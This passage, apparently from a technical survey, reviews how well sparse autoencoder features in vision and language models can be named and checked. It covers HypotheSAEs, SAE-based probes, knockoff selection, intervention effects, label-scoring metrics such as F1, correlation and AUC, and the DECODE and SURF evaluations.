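Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether autoencoder units in vision models are interpretable. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three backbones and three image datasets. For up to 200 units in each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the unit from captions of image patches that activated it. The same model then used the description to predict the unit's activation on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual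 activations.

| Autoencoder design | Share of units active | Variance reconstructed | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | about 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

Every autoencoder reconstructed its input well, but no average description score exceeded 0.43, so a developer can't infer from good reconstruction that the units will be easy to name. Chiaburu and colleagues also measured whether each unit has a single meaning. Neither this measure nor the description score correlated strongly with sparsity, reconstruction or the similarity of the dictionary vectors, and the two didn't correlate strongly with each other.

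Two differences limit how far the experiment's results apply to the heads in this section. The standard and TopK autoencoders were hardly sparse, with half or a fifth of their units active at once, compared with fewer than 0.5% in De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet autoencoder. They were also trained on thousands of images, while Rao and colleagues used millions.

The captions are another source of error, because a unit may detect a pattern that the captioning model doesn't mention. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the score fell to about zero, so the captions do carry information. In a survey of 16 people, participants' scores on individual images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the survey covered only two units and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of a low score comes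 from the unit and how much from the models that describe it.

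## Heads on sparse autoencoder features in text

M-CBM keeps an autoencoder unit's name and trains a new feature to match it, but that feature can still pick up other information from the backbone. Some researchers who work with text instead have a language model judge which texts fit the name, then predict the outcome from those judgments alone.

### Selecting and naming the units

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced HypotheSAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The method looks for properties of a text that are associated with an outcome, such as properties of a headline associated with more clicks. It explains a dataset instead of a classifier, but its core is a sparse head on autoencoder units.

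An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers. An autoencoder trained on the same dataset then represents each vector with a few active units, for example at most 32 of 1,024 for restaurant reviews. A lasso regression, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, predicts the outcome from these units. Movva and colleagues adjust the penalty until exactly 20 weights are nonzero. As in AnyBottle, units are selected before they are named, so only 20 need to be named and checked. The whole procedure cost $1.29 for a dataset of congressional speeches.

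Movva and colleagues name a unit by giving GPT-4o ten texts that activate the unit strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and asking for a phrase that fits only the strong ones. Weakly activating texts are harder to tell apart from the strong ones than texts that don't activate the unit, so using them makes the phrase more precise. GPT-4o writes three candidates. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks whether each candidate applies to each of 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and the candidate with the highest F1 becomes the name.

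This F1 score ignores texts on which the unit does not fire, which are the great majority. Suppose a unit fires on 3% of reviews, and its name also fits 5% of the other reviews. Even if the name fit every review on which the unit fires, the unit would fire on only 38% of the reviews that fit the name, and the F1 score would not reflect this.

### Replacing the unit with its name

For the main test, GPT-4o-mini reads new texts, without the units' activations, and answers yes or no to whether each of the 20 names applies. A second regression predicts the outcome from these answers. Movva and colleagues count a name as a finding if its coefficient differs significantly from zero when the other 19 names are also in the regression. Because they test 20 names at once, they require a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

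They used three datasets. The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article, and the task is to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate. The other tasks are to predict the star rating of a Yelp restaurant review and the party of a speaker in the US Congress of 2005–07. The table gives the number of significant names out of 20, followed by the fit of the regression on all 20, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for headlines and speeches and by the share of variance explained (R²) for reviews.

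| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15; 0.69 | 15; 0.76 | 15; 0.70 |
| BERTopic, which clusters texts into topics | 1; 0.62 | 12; 0.65 | 10; 0.64 |
| NLParam, which names the neurons of a small network trained on the outcome | 5; 0.66 | 11; 0.58 | 8; 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model with labeled examples | 3; 0.65 | 12; 0.78 | 5; 0.68 |

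Of the 60 HypotheSAEs names, 45 were significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method. For example, headlines that mention surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines that ask the reader a question got fewer.

This replacement test is stronger than inspecting a unit's top examples. A comparison with ten highly activating texts, like the ratings of top images, doesn't show what the unit does on ordinary texts or whether the named property is related to the outcome. In the replacement test, the prediction has to come from the words of the label, and a misnamed unit can't contribute through its activations because the regression doesn't include them. If De Santis and colleagues' bird classifier had to rely on an annotator's answers about "bird pizza", every answer would be no and the concept would predict nothing. Yes-or-no answers also limit leakage, as in Park's hard bottleneck.

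Movva and colleagues showed how much the wording of a name matters. They generated ten names for each of the 20 review units and compared the names with the highest and lowest F1. For one unit, the best name was about disputes over billing or refunds, and the worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint. Either could sound right to someone reading a few examples, but on new reviews the billing name explained 10% of the variance in ratings and the other explained 0.3%. Across all 20 units, the best names together explained 76% of the variance and the worst explained 61%.

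The 61% also shows that names can predict ratings well even when they describe their units badly, which is a weakness of the test. The worst names had a median F1 of 0.53, below the 0.67 that a name fitting every text would have scored. "Complains about rude staff" goes with a low rating whichever unit it was written for. Passing the test shows that the words predict the outcome, which is weaker evidence that they describe the unit.

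A name's failure to reach significance is also ambiguous, since the annotator may have made mistakes or another name may already cover the same property. In a large sample, however, near-synonyms can all reach significance. Six of the 15 significant names for reviews are complaints about staff or service, so the count overstates the number of separate findings.

Movva and colleagues also measured where the method loses predictive power. For headlines, replacing the embeddings with autoencoder units caused the largest loss, lowering the AUC by 0.08. For reviews, replacing the 20 units with their names caused most of the loss, lowering R² by 0.06. For speeches, the names predicted as well as the units, which the researchers take as a sign that the names were very accurate. But a name can also predict the outcome through its own meaning, which may have offset some poor matches between names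 and units.

A test on Wikipedia articles with known topics suggests that even a name that looks right needs checking. The method produced the name "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" when the true category was Atlantic tropical cyclones. GPT-4o judged the two phrases equivalent in meaning, but the F1 between the sets of articles matching each was only 0.52, probably because many storms occur in other oceans.

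### How much prediction a name can lose

Movva and colleagues prove a bound that connects a unit's predictive power, the accuracy of its name and the name's predictive power. Let $Z$ be 1 if the unit fires on a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat Z$ be 1 if the text fits the name, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The predictive power of the name is its separation,

$$S(\hat Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat Z=0]\,\big|$$

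and $S(Z)$ is the same quantity for the unit. The mismatch between unit and name is

$$\delta = \frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\ \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

where recall is the share of texts activating the unit that fit the name, and precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the unit. The bound is then

$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta$$

The proof compares averages over overlapping sets of texts. Because $Y$ is between 0 and 1, its average over texts that fit the name differs from its average over texts that activate the unit by at most $1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}$. A similar bound holds for texts that don't fit the name and texts that don't activate the unit, and adding the two bounds gives the denominator.

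For example, suppose a unit fires on 10% of speeches, and Democrats gave 70% of those speeches and 45% of the rest. The unit's separation is 0.25. If the name also fits 10% of speeches, with recall and precision of 90%, then $\delta = 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, and the name's separation is at least 0.14. If recall and precision are 70%, $\delta$ is 0.33, which is more than the unit's separation, so the bound no longer guarantees that the name's separation is positive. That guarantee requires recall and precision above 77.5%.

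Units with smaller separations need more accurate names. For a separation of 0.15, near the upper end for most of the significant headline names, recall and precision would have to exceed about 87%. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the mismatched texts have the least favorable outcomes possible. If the mismatches were unrelated to party, the name with 70% recall and precision would keep about two thirds of the unit's separation. Users also can't put the method's F1 score into the formula, which requires recall and precision over all texts.

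### Accurate names with misleading causes

Even an accurate, predictive name can mislead readers about why the outcome occurs. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" and details of Senate votes were among the best predictors of Republican speeches. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and the majority party manages the schedule, so these names probably reflect which party was in charge rather than what Republicans believe.

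*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by letting researchers list other variables to account for when selecting units. If they listed whether a speaker was managing the schedule, units that only mark this role should be less likely to be selected. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, combines autoencoder units with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once.

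Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, the data show which headline caused more clicks. But a headline that mentions surprise may also differ from the others in other ways, such as being longer or more personal, so the data don't show that adding surprise to a given headline would help.

### Probing language models with a few units

Sparse heads can also take a language model's internal activations as input. A classifier trained on such activations is called a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if autoencoder units capture a model's concepts, probes built on them should have an advantage, especially when training data are poor.

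They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. They took the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the autoencoder probe, they selected the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The baselines applied five methods to the original activations: ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

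Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder probes add anything to a practitioner's other methods. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe was chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. They then tried four harder conditions.

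| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Average benefit from autoencoder units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without autoencoder probes | None |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without autoencoder probes | None |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of training labels flipped | Autoencoder probe against logistic regression | None |
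| Shifted data | Different language, spelling or style in test texts, 8 tasks | Autoencoder probe against logistic regression | None; often worse |

One unit failed under shifted data because it detected something narrower than its label described. The label was mentions of living rooms, and the unit had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the unit was most active on the English words and inactive on the French ones. "The English phrase 'living room'" would have been a more accurate label, but nobody could have learned this from English examples alone.

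Other labels were wrong from the start. A unit that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another unit, described as detecting strings of numbers, distinguished Obama-era headlines from others with an AUC of 0.78. Kantamneni and colleagues treat this unit as spurious, but the description could also be wrong. A replacement test would help decide by measuring how well the presence of numbers alone identifies the headlines.

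Autoencoder units did help Kantamneni and colleagues find a spurious correlation. One unit distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. It could do this because the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. The researchers then ran their baseline, an ordinary logistic regression probe, on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation, so the baseline could have led to the same discovery.

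The results were similar for CoLA, a grammar dataset. A unit that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the dataset's labels, and judging by the majority vote of three language models, about 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also picked out mislabeled sentences, but the single unit was considerably more accurate on them.

These findings weaken one argument for trusting the labels, that a dictionary of the model's real concepts should make probes more robust. Probes built on the dictionary could still be easier to read, but only if the names are right. A user may accept slightly lower accuracy for a probe with 16 named terms, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that units can separate several influences that a single baseline probe would merge.

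### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these negative results concern the wrong kind of task. The same five authors wrote HypotheSAEs. When a user already knows which concept to look for, such as mentions of dogs, there are many ways to detect it without an autoencoder. An autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so a probe on its units has no obvious advantage. Autoencoders are instead good at listing concepts that nobody specified in advance, from which the user can pick those that predict clicks or explain a model's behavior.

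They add that unreliable units can still be used to discover concepts, because once a unit has suggested a concept, researchers can annotate the data for it directly and stop using the activations. The annotations will correct for a unit that missed half the relevant texts, and they will fail to predict the outcome if the unit's name is useless.

This works well for rejecting bad names but doesn't recover good concepts that were badly named. A researcher who tested "names of researchers" for the Italy unit would correctly reject that name, and might never learn that Italy was the relevant concept. Annotations can replace a unit when the goal is to explain clicks, but not when it is to explain a deployed classifier that uses the unit's activations, because the replacement is a different model, as with M-CBM.

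The division between known and unknown concepts also doesn't fully explain the negative results. The punctuation shortcut and the errors in CoLA were discoveries, and logistic regression could find both. But Kantamneni and colleagues first found them with autoencoder units, and tried logistic regression only after they knew what to look for. Peng and colleagues also point out that HypotheSAEs performed better than a version that selected dimensions of the embedding directly, which suggests that the autoencoder contributes something to discovery.

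### Controlling false discoveries

With thousands of units to choose from, some will appear to predict an outcome by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to limit such errors with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates an artificial copy of each unit. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but carry no information about the outcome beyond what the originals provide. A lasso regression then gets both sets, and each unit's score is the difference between the absolute weights of the original and its copy:

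$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a unit adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are equally likely to get the larger weight. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects all units with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}} \le q$$

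and $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this method to film reviews and the small language model Pythia-70M, using the 512 most active of 32,768 units. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 units. At most 11 units can have scored below the negative threshold, because $(1+11)/129$ is 9.3% and a twelfth unit would have raised the ratio above 10%.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of these highly active units are noise or spurious, but the method doesn't support this. It limits false positives among the selected units but provides no guarantee about the rejected ones. A unit for "awful" may be rejected because a unit for "terrible" already provides the same information. Enkhbayar also describes units with strongly negative scores as misleading, although some units that are merely uninformative should also get negative scores under this method.

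The guarantee for the selected units is uncertain as well. The method generates copies as if activations followed bell curves, but autoencoder activations are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring units fires on only 5.2% of inputs, so a bell-curve copy imitates it poorly. The experiment used one random seed, and the only reported accuracy (77.4%) is on the training data. Even with a perfect guarantee, the method would only show that a unit predicts sentiment. As Enkhbayar notes, it doesn't explain what the unit represents.

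### Prediction and intervention

A unit can also be a real predictor of a model's output without affecting it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, where two activations always have the same value $X$ and the model's output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first activation gives a slope of 1, but changing the first activation alone does not change the output. Ordinary data cannot reveal this, because the two activations never differ in it.

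Their general result extends this example. Ordinary prompts show how the output changes only along directions in which the activations actually vary. If an edit moves the activations in another direction, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. To find the effect, researchers have to use the model itself. For a model with activations $H$ and output $F(H)$, and an edit $\Delta(H)$, Guo and colleagues define the intervention's first-order effect as

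$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ gives the output's sensitivity to each activation, and computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

They compared this with the change implied by a linear probe and proved that the gap between the two has three sources. The output may respond nonlinearly to the edit, which a linear probe can't capture. The probe's estimate may include the effects of other activations that vary with the unit but that the edit leaves alone, as in the example above. When the size of the edit differs between prompts, it may be largest where the model is especially sensitive or insensitive to it.

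The experiments covered four language models and eleven tasks, such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For units selected by FDFI, a recent feature-importance method that accounts for dependence between features, the median effect of a small edit was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient. The researchers also switched off single units. When this had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly 91–97% of the time and the probe 17–35%. The probe scored so low partly because it read only the last token, where many of the selected units never fire, and the researchers counted the resulting predictions of zero as wrong.

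The choice of units therefore depends on the criterion. For every model and task, units selected by the gradient method had larger average effects on new prompts than units selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. But the gradient is only reliable for moderate edits. When Guo and colleagues set units to five times their maximum observed activation, the gradient's predictions were off by more than half the actual effect in most cases.

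These results apply when someone uses a sparse probe to explain the original language model. A large weight on a unit named "Turkey" shows that the unit helps the probe predict the model's answer, but the model may compute that answer from something else. The results don't apply to a sparse head's own score, which is an exact sum of contributions.

### A detector for AI-written text

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows HypotheSAEs in using autoencoder units to find specific linguistic cues of AI-written text, and reports that these cues make strong classifiers. The paper describes the usual check on a unit's description as simulation, in which a language model predicts the unit's activations from the description alone. Chiaburu and colleagues used this method for image units.

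Simulation is a more direct test than replacement of whether a description matches a unit, but it doesn't test whether the description predicts the outcome. A unit that fires on periods could get a nearly perfect simulation score with the description "periods". A reader of the detector's explanation might then conclude that AI-written text uses more periods, when the difference in Kantamneni and colleagues' data was in the last token. A replacement test with the same description would reveal the mistake. Almost every text contains periods, so an annotator would answer yes for both human and AI writing, and the answers would predict almost nothing.

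## Which scores detect a wrong feature label

Simulation and replacement can give opposite results for the label "periods", so a developer who relies on a score needs to know which mistakes it detects. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, puts the scoring methods of 19 studies in a common mathematical form and tests whether each of 18 scores falls when a label is too broad or too narrow.

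### Comparing activations with the named concept

Each method compares two lists that cover the same inputs. One holds the feature's activations, and the other records whether each input contains the named concept, according to human raters, existing annotations or a model. Many scores also need a cutoff that divides the inputs into active and inactive ones. If $A$ is the set of active inputs and $C$ the set of inputs that contain the concept, then

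$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap C|}{|A|+|C|}$$

Recall and precision mean the same here as in Movva and colleagues' bound. Researchers who treat the feature as a detector of the concept swap the two terms, so published figures are easy to misread.

Correlation needs no cutoff. For activations $a_i$ and concept values $c_i$ on $n$ inputs, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it is

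$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has two versions. The paper uses "AUC" for the chance that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. Inverse AUC, the version Debole and colleagues used, compares activations on inputs with and without the concept.

Suppose 1,000 photographs include 50 dogs, 20 of them brown, and 150 other animals. A feature fires equally strongly on all 50 dogs and on nothing else.

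| Score | "dog" | "animal" | "brown dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Inverse AUC | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

Recall gives the label "animal" a perfect score although the feature does not activate on three quarters of the animals. Precision gives "brown dog" a perfect score although most of the dogs that activate the feature are not brown. F1 and correlation penalize both labels heavily.

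Accuracy and both kinds of AUC are lower for a wrong label, but sometimes only slightly, and the difference shrinks as the concept becomes rarer. If we add 99,000 photographs without animals, AUC for "animal" and inverse AUC for "brown dog" both rise above 0.999, while the F1 scores stay at 0.40 and 0.57. A high inverse AUC, like those De Santis and colleagues report for their concept layers, therefore doesn't rule out a label that is too narrow, especially when few test images activate the feature.

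### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng built two tests on this idea. The missing-labels test starts with the correct list of which inputs contain the concept and erases each positive entry with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by marking random inputs as containing the concept until the list has about twice as many positive entries. A useful score should fall in both tests. The researchers put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of features in both tests, on real features and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

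The real features came from eight settings. Four were the final and hidden layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet or Places365, and two were the output layers of GPT-2 language models. The other two were the concept neurons of a bottleneck trained on bird attributes and linear probes for the same attributes. Most of these features have a known correct label, but hidden neurons don't, so the researchers labeled each one with the class or category name that fit best.

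The table shows how often selected scores fell, first averaged over the eight settings and then for the bottleneck's concept neurons alone.

| Score | Missing labels, % | Extra labels, % | Bottleneck, missing, % | Bottleneck, extra, % | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | 100 | 0 | no |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | 38.3 | 100 | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 86.9 | 100 | no |
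| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | 100 | 100 | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | no |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | yes |

Cosine similarity and intersection over union (the Jaccard index) also passed. Erasing entries at random doesn't change precision on average, so precision's 45.7% reflects chance fluctuations.

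Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Take a feature that matches its concept perfectly and is active on a share $\gamma$ of the inputs. Doubling the positive entries lowers F1 by one third for any $\gamma$. But it lowers balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and on inactive inputs, by only

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

This is 0.056 if the feature is active on one in ten inputs and 0.00005 if it is active on one in 10,000. Both kinds of AUC passed on the bottleneck's neurons because each bird attribute appears in at least 5% of the images. Many sparse autoencoder units fire far less often, so the same scores may not work for them.

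Replacing labels with real categories had much the same effect as the random changes. When the researchers replaced a class with its next broader category in the WordNet dictionary, AUC fell for only 52% of class neurons, while F1 and correlation fell for over 99%. F1 did less well in the final layer of the Places365 classifier, where it fell for only 57% of neurons in the missing-labels test, compared with an average above 90% over all settings. This may be because the cutoff counted so few inputs as active that erasing entries hardly changed F1.

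Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so the researchers also checked whether each score ranks correct labels above wrong ones for features with known functions. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, F1 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But cosine similarity depends on a feature's average value. Its result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bottleneck's concept neurons, and no other score's result changed. They advise against relying on any score that failed either test and prefer correlation to cosine similarity.

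Correlation also suits sparse heads because they apply no cutoff, and their weights and bias can compensate for the shifts and rescalings that correlation ignores. But a correlation of 0.46 doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. A developer needs separate recall and precision scores to tell.

### What the most active inputs leave out

When people rate whether a label fits a feature's ten strongest images, they measure recall on those ten images alone. Suppose the dog feature fires on all dogs but most strongly on brown ones, so the top ten images all show brown dogs. "Brown dog", "dog" and "animal" would each fit all ten images. The 30 dogs that count against "brown dog" have lower activations, so the raters never see them. They also don't see the 150 other animals that count against "animal".

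A neuron's lower activations affect the model's performance. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports an experiment that removed ResNet-50's neurons one at a time and measured the change in ImageNet performance. On average, a neuron's 15 most activating images accounted for 0.258% of its total impact, and the top 100 for 1.522%.

A random sample includes lower activations and inactive inputs but few examples of a rare concept, so evaluators often combine top inputs with random ones. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tried this with 25 of each, the correlation fell for only 60% of features in the extra-labels test. The sample contained far too many active inputs, which made the score behave like recall.

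Researchers can correct for such oversampling by giving each input a weight. In their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues used the image-text model SigLIP to estimate which images contain the concept. They showed raters mostly the images likely to affect the correlation, and weighted each answer to correct for how much more or less often its image appeared than in a uniform sample. This required about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling. Together with a better way of combining raters' answers, it reduced the estimated cost of scoring 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720.

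Of the five naming methods in that study, the best was the one from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which fits its labels to the whole range of activations. Its average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for two newer methods based on language models. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the newer methods concentrate on the images with the strongest activations and so produce labels that are too specific.

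Random inputs are also unlikely to include the cases that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose the 150 other animals include five wolves, and someone labels the dog feature "canine". A sample of 25 inactive photographs would include a wolf only about one time in eight. To detect this mistake, an evaluator has to look for near misses deliberately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) does this by including inputs on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar dictionary vector is active.

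Near misses are especially important for autoencoders because of feature absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a "math" feature that does not activate on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. Every text that activates the "math" feature is about math, so the label looks right. The label is too broad, but this can be seen only from the algebra texts that don't activate the feature.

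### Where automated naming goes wrong

A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the feature has no single meaning for a label to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes for 16,384 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each described every feature. Three scores then measured how well each description distinguished text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. One score used individual words, one used whole passages and one used similarity in meaning.

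Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours independently sorting the features into five categories with an interactive tool. For each feature, they looked at 20 activating texts, drawn evenly from four levels of activation strength. Each researcher sorted about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier trained on those decisions sorted the rest.

| Category | What the experts found | Features sorted by hand | All features |
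|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The description fits | 41, 40, 61 | 8,403; 7,567; 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no coherent pattern | 16, 20, 25 | 7,123; 7,369; 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The description omits a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 3, 6, 4 | 70; 1,187; 820 |
| Missed context | The description omits a topic or tone | 2, 3, 2 | 731; 243; 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26, 16, 14 | 57; 18; 42 |

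By these counts, 45–51% of the features have good descriptions, 43–46% are noisy, and 5–9% are coherent but badly described. If this is right, better prompts for the describing models would help little, because most of the failures come from the autoencoder.

The exact percentages are uncertain. One of the researchers, assisted by Claude Opus 4.8, assigned reference categories to 233 features. The experts' decisions matched these fairly well, with an F1 averaged over the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The features sorted by hand weren't a random sample either, but among them too, noisy features outnumbered bad descriptions, 61 to 20.

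Kim and colleagues also sorted the features using only the automatic scores. This method accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% of them, while the individual experts' sessions identified 67–87%. The comparison disadvantaged the scores because the rule accepted any average above 0.35, although Kim and colleagues give 0.5 as the result of guessing. A stricter cutoff would reject more noisy features, but it might also reject good descriptions. The scores also used randomly chosen inactive texts, which are easy to tell from active ones.

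Some failures are visible only when someone compares two features. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another fired only on "state". Each description fit its own feature's activating texts, but an expert who read the two sets of texts side by side noticed that the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state".

### Whether the explained features account for the output

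All the scores so far compare a label with a feature's activations. A separate question is whether the features in an explanation, whatever their names, account for what the model outputs. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test this for methods that discover concepts in a trained image model and report how important each one is for each class. A reader of such an explanation would naturally multiply each concept's value by its importance and add up the results, so their measure, called SURF, does the same:

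$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the model's last set of activations, $p_{i,k}(h)$ is the value of concept $k$ in the explanation for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja convert the sums $\hat y_i$ into class probabilities $\hat p_i$ and compare them with the model's own probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

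averaged over the test images. If the model gives woodpecker 90% and heron 10%, and the explanation implies 70% and 30%, the error is 0.2. SURF also includes the average error in the class scores before conversion to probabilities.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used the final layer of a ResNet-50 classifier for 101 kinds of object as a perfect explanation, then randomized the importances, and then the concepts too. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. An older measure still gave a perfect result with random importances because its calculation doesn't use them. Under another, the fully random explanation predicted the model's top class 97.6% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the perfect one. That measure trains a small neural network to connect the concepts to the output, so its result depends partly on how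 well the training goes.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. A method called ICE matched the model's top class on 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628. So an explanation can nearly always match the model's top class and still be wrong about how probable the model rates that class or which other classes it rates as likely. The ranking also depended on the task, and a method called MCD had a lower error than the autoencoder for predicting attributes of faces.

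For a sparse head, the test is informative only when someone uses the head to explain the original dense network. Similar accuracy alone does not justify that use, because the two models can still assign different probabilities.

Like a head's accuracy, the SURF error doesn't depend on the concepts' names. An explanation could name five features correctly and still have a large error because the model also relies on others. Kumar and Ahuja note that their measure doesn't assess interpretability. The measure also applies only to a model's last layer, where the output is a linear function of the activations.

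An autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy is not a reliable substitute for this test. Delisle and Tan found that a few extremely large activations can put almost all of the variance in a single direction. In the image model DINOv2, their autoencoder left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. The reconstruction could therefore omit features that matter to a classifier without noticeably affecting the usual score.

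### When the same model names and judges

Even a good formula depends on an accurate record of which inputs contain the concept. A model often supplies that record, and sometimes the same model also proposed the label. In DECODE, Llama 3.1 70B was one of the three models that wrote descriptions, and it also judged two of the three scores. M-CBM also uses one model for both tasks, and HypotheSAEs uses two closely related models.

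A judge can't simply approve its own label, because its predictions are checked against activations from the network under study. In the benchmark from *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6-Terra reads a description of a feature and predicts which of two images activates it more. If the description is useless, about half of the predictions will be wrong. Kim and colleagues likewise argue that asking their judge to classify texts, instead of rating descriptions, reduces its preference for its own writing.

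These scores can miss a wrong label when the namer and the judge share an error of perception. Suppose a feature fires on all dogs and foxes, and a model that mistakes foxes for dogs names it "dog". If the same model then marks every fox as a dog, recall, precision and correlation will all be perfect. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests can't reveal the error, because they check the formula and assume the original annotations are right.

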